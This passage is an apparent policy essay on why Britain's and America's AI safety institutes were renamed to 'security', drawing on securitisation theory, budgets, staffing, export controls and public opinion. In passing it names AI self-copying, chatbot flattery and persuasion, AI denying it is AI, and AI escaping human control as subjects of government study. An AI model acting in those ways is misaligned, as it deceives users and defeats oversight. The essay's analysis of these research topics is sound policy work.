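One objection to worrying about the new names is that people were already securitising AI when they called the subject safety. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement signed by many prominent researchers and executives. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as threat-based "macrosecuritisation", which means presenting something as a threat to humanity.

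Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that such claims already influence policy and draw attention away from present harms. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023.

Khlaaf makes a related argument about the military in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written with Sarah Myers West. They start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. AI has no comparable agreed limit. Khlaaf and Myers West say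 that, in its absence, AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have used talk of extinction and an arms race with China to justify faster military adoption with weaker checks. If this is right, the move towards defence began under the word "safety", and restoring the old names wouldn't reverse it.

The objection is partly right. The 2023 statement had authoritative speakers and named a threat to survival, the first two parts of securitisation. But its signatories asked only that reducing the threat be "a global priority", which governments could make it through ordinary laws and research funding. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute earlier that year went further and called for a six-month pause in training AI systems, but no government imposed one. California's governor also vetoed a 2024 bill that, according to Bareis and colleagues, presented AI in terms of existential risk.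 People had tried to securitise AI in the name of safety but had trouble persuading the officials who could act.

It also matters whom the speaker wants to protect. A threat to humanity gives rival countries a reason to cooperate, while a threat to one nation can give them a reason to compete. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Nathan Sears's finding that great powers tend to put national power first when rivalry is strong. A change from "safety" to "national security" could therefore make international agreements harder to reach, even if scientists' daily work stayed the same.

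Securitisation theory may also help explain why weapons stayed on the British agenda when bias didn't. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people resist a claim about a threat less when they have no direct experience to compare it with. Hardly anyone has experience of a weapon designed with AI, but someone rejected by a biased hiring program can judge a minister's claims about bias. Kyle gave a different explanation, so this one is only a possibility.

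### Tests of a real change

A name is easy to choose, so commitments such as money, staff or political effort are better signals of a government's priorities. The table compares the two institutions on five such signals.

| Signal | What would show a change of priorities | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Money moves from one subject to another | £66 million a year in mid-2026, with no breakdown by subject | $10 million a year, with no breakdown by subject |
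| Hiring | New specialists replace those in other subjects | A new crime team, slow to find a leader, alongside alignment researchers | One director fired within days in 2026, and a replacement who soon resigned |
| Grants | Outside researchers get money for different work | £27 million from AISI and partners for research on alignment | Not among the centre's six official tasks |
| Publications | Some subjects disappear and others take their place | Hacking, self-copying, persuasion and flattery by chatbots | Testing guides, but by August 2026 no new reports on individual systems |
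| Legal powers | The institution can demand access or stop a release | None | None for the centre, though its parent department used export controls |

The grants and publications are the strongest evidence that the British change was mostly a change of name. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask, in speech and text and across five languages. This has more to do with everyday users than with spies or criminals. Later that month AISI published a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security".

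In the United States, the staffing and publications suggest a larger change, but not a simple move from safety to security. The centre's small budget and unstable leadership suggest that the administration gave its work a low priority for much of this period, whether that work was called safety or security. A government that wanted strong testing for national security would have good reason to fund it and keep a director in place.

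Neither record includes a comparison of spending by subject before and after the renaming. If AISI had spent a tenth of its 2024 budget on bias and nothing on it in 2026, that would settle much of the argument with the Ada Lovelace Institute. If it had spent almost nothing on bias in 2024 either, Kyle's claim that the institute's priorities hadn't changed would be much more plausible.

### Whether "security" brings stronger action

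If securitisation theory is right, governments that speak of security should sometimes intervene more forcefully than those that speak of safety. Jade Leung, now AISI's vice-chair, made such a prediction in her 2019 Oxford doctoral thesis. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, she expected governments to restrict AI developers, particularly through export controls justified by national security. The American government did this in June 2026, and went further than Biden's order on "safe" AI had.

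The British government has spoken of AI security since February 2025, but the change of word did not give AISI the power to compel companies to share their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that only new legislation could do that. The EU used ordinary lawmaking to pass binding rules that contain both words.

Existing law probably explains these differences better than vocabulary does. The Commerce Department already had export-control powers it could use within days, while an American official worried about accidents had no comparable law. The two explanations overlap, however, because lawmakers wrote export controls for security purposes. A minister who calls a problem a security matter may gain powers that Parliament or Congress created for older threats.

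Treating AI as a security issue could appeal to people who want strict limits on dangerous models, but they may not get the limits they want. Security measures such as export controls also can't make a hiring system fair. Officials can use security powers with little public explanation, and Wæver warned in 1993 that states may exploit securitisation to expand their power without good reason.

### How the public hears the two words

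Birtwistle said the narrower focus was "out of step with what the public wants and expects", and Kyle said the opposite, but neither cited a survey. The debate over the renamings lacks direct evidence of how people understand the two words.

The closest evidence is an analysis by Carvão and colleagues of 10,068 public comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Close to 94% of civil society respondents emphasised the public interest, responsible AI or safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies supported faster development with fewer restraints. But people who write to the government about AI aren't typical of the public, and the 94% figure combines several concerns. The administration also asked about its plans for AI, not what to call an institute, so someone who wanted more attention to safety might have been happy with the name "AI Security Institute".

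A simple experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could describe an "AI Safety Institute" to half of a representative sample and an "AI Security Institute" to the other half, in otherwise identical words, then ask both groups whether they expected the institute to work on hacking, biased hiring, faulty medical advice or AI systems that escape human control. If the answers were much the same, the public would have little reason to care which name a minister chose. If people expected only the Safety Institute to deal with faulty medical advice, the new name would have changed what they thought the government was protecting them from.
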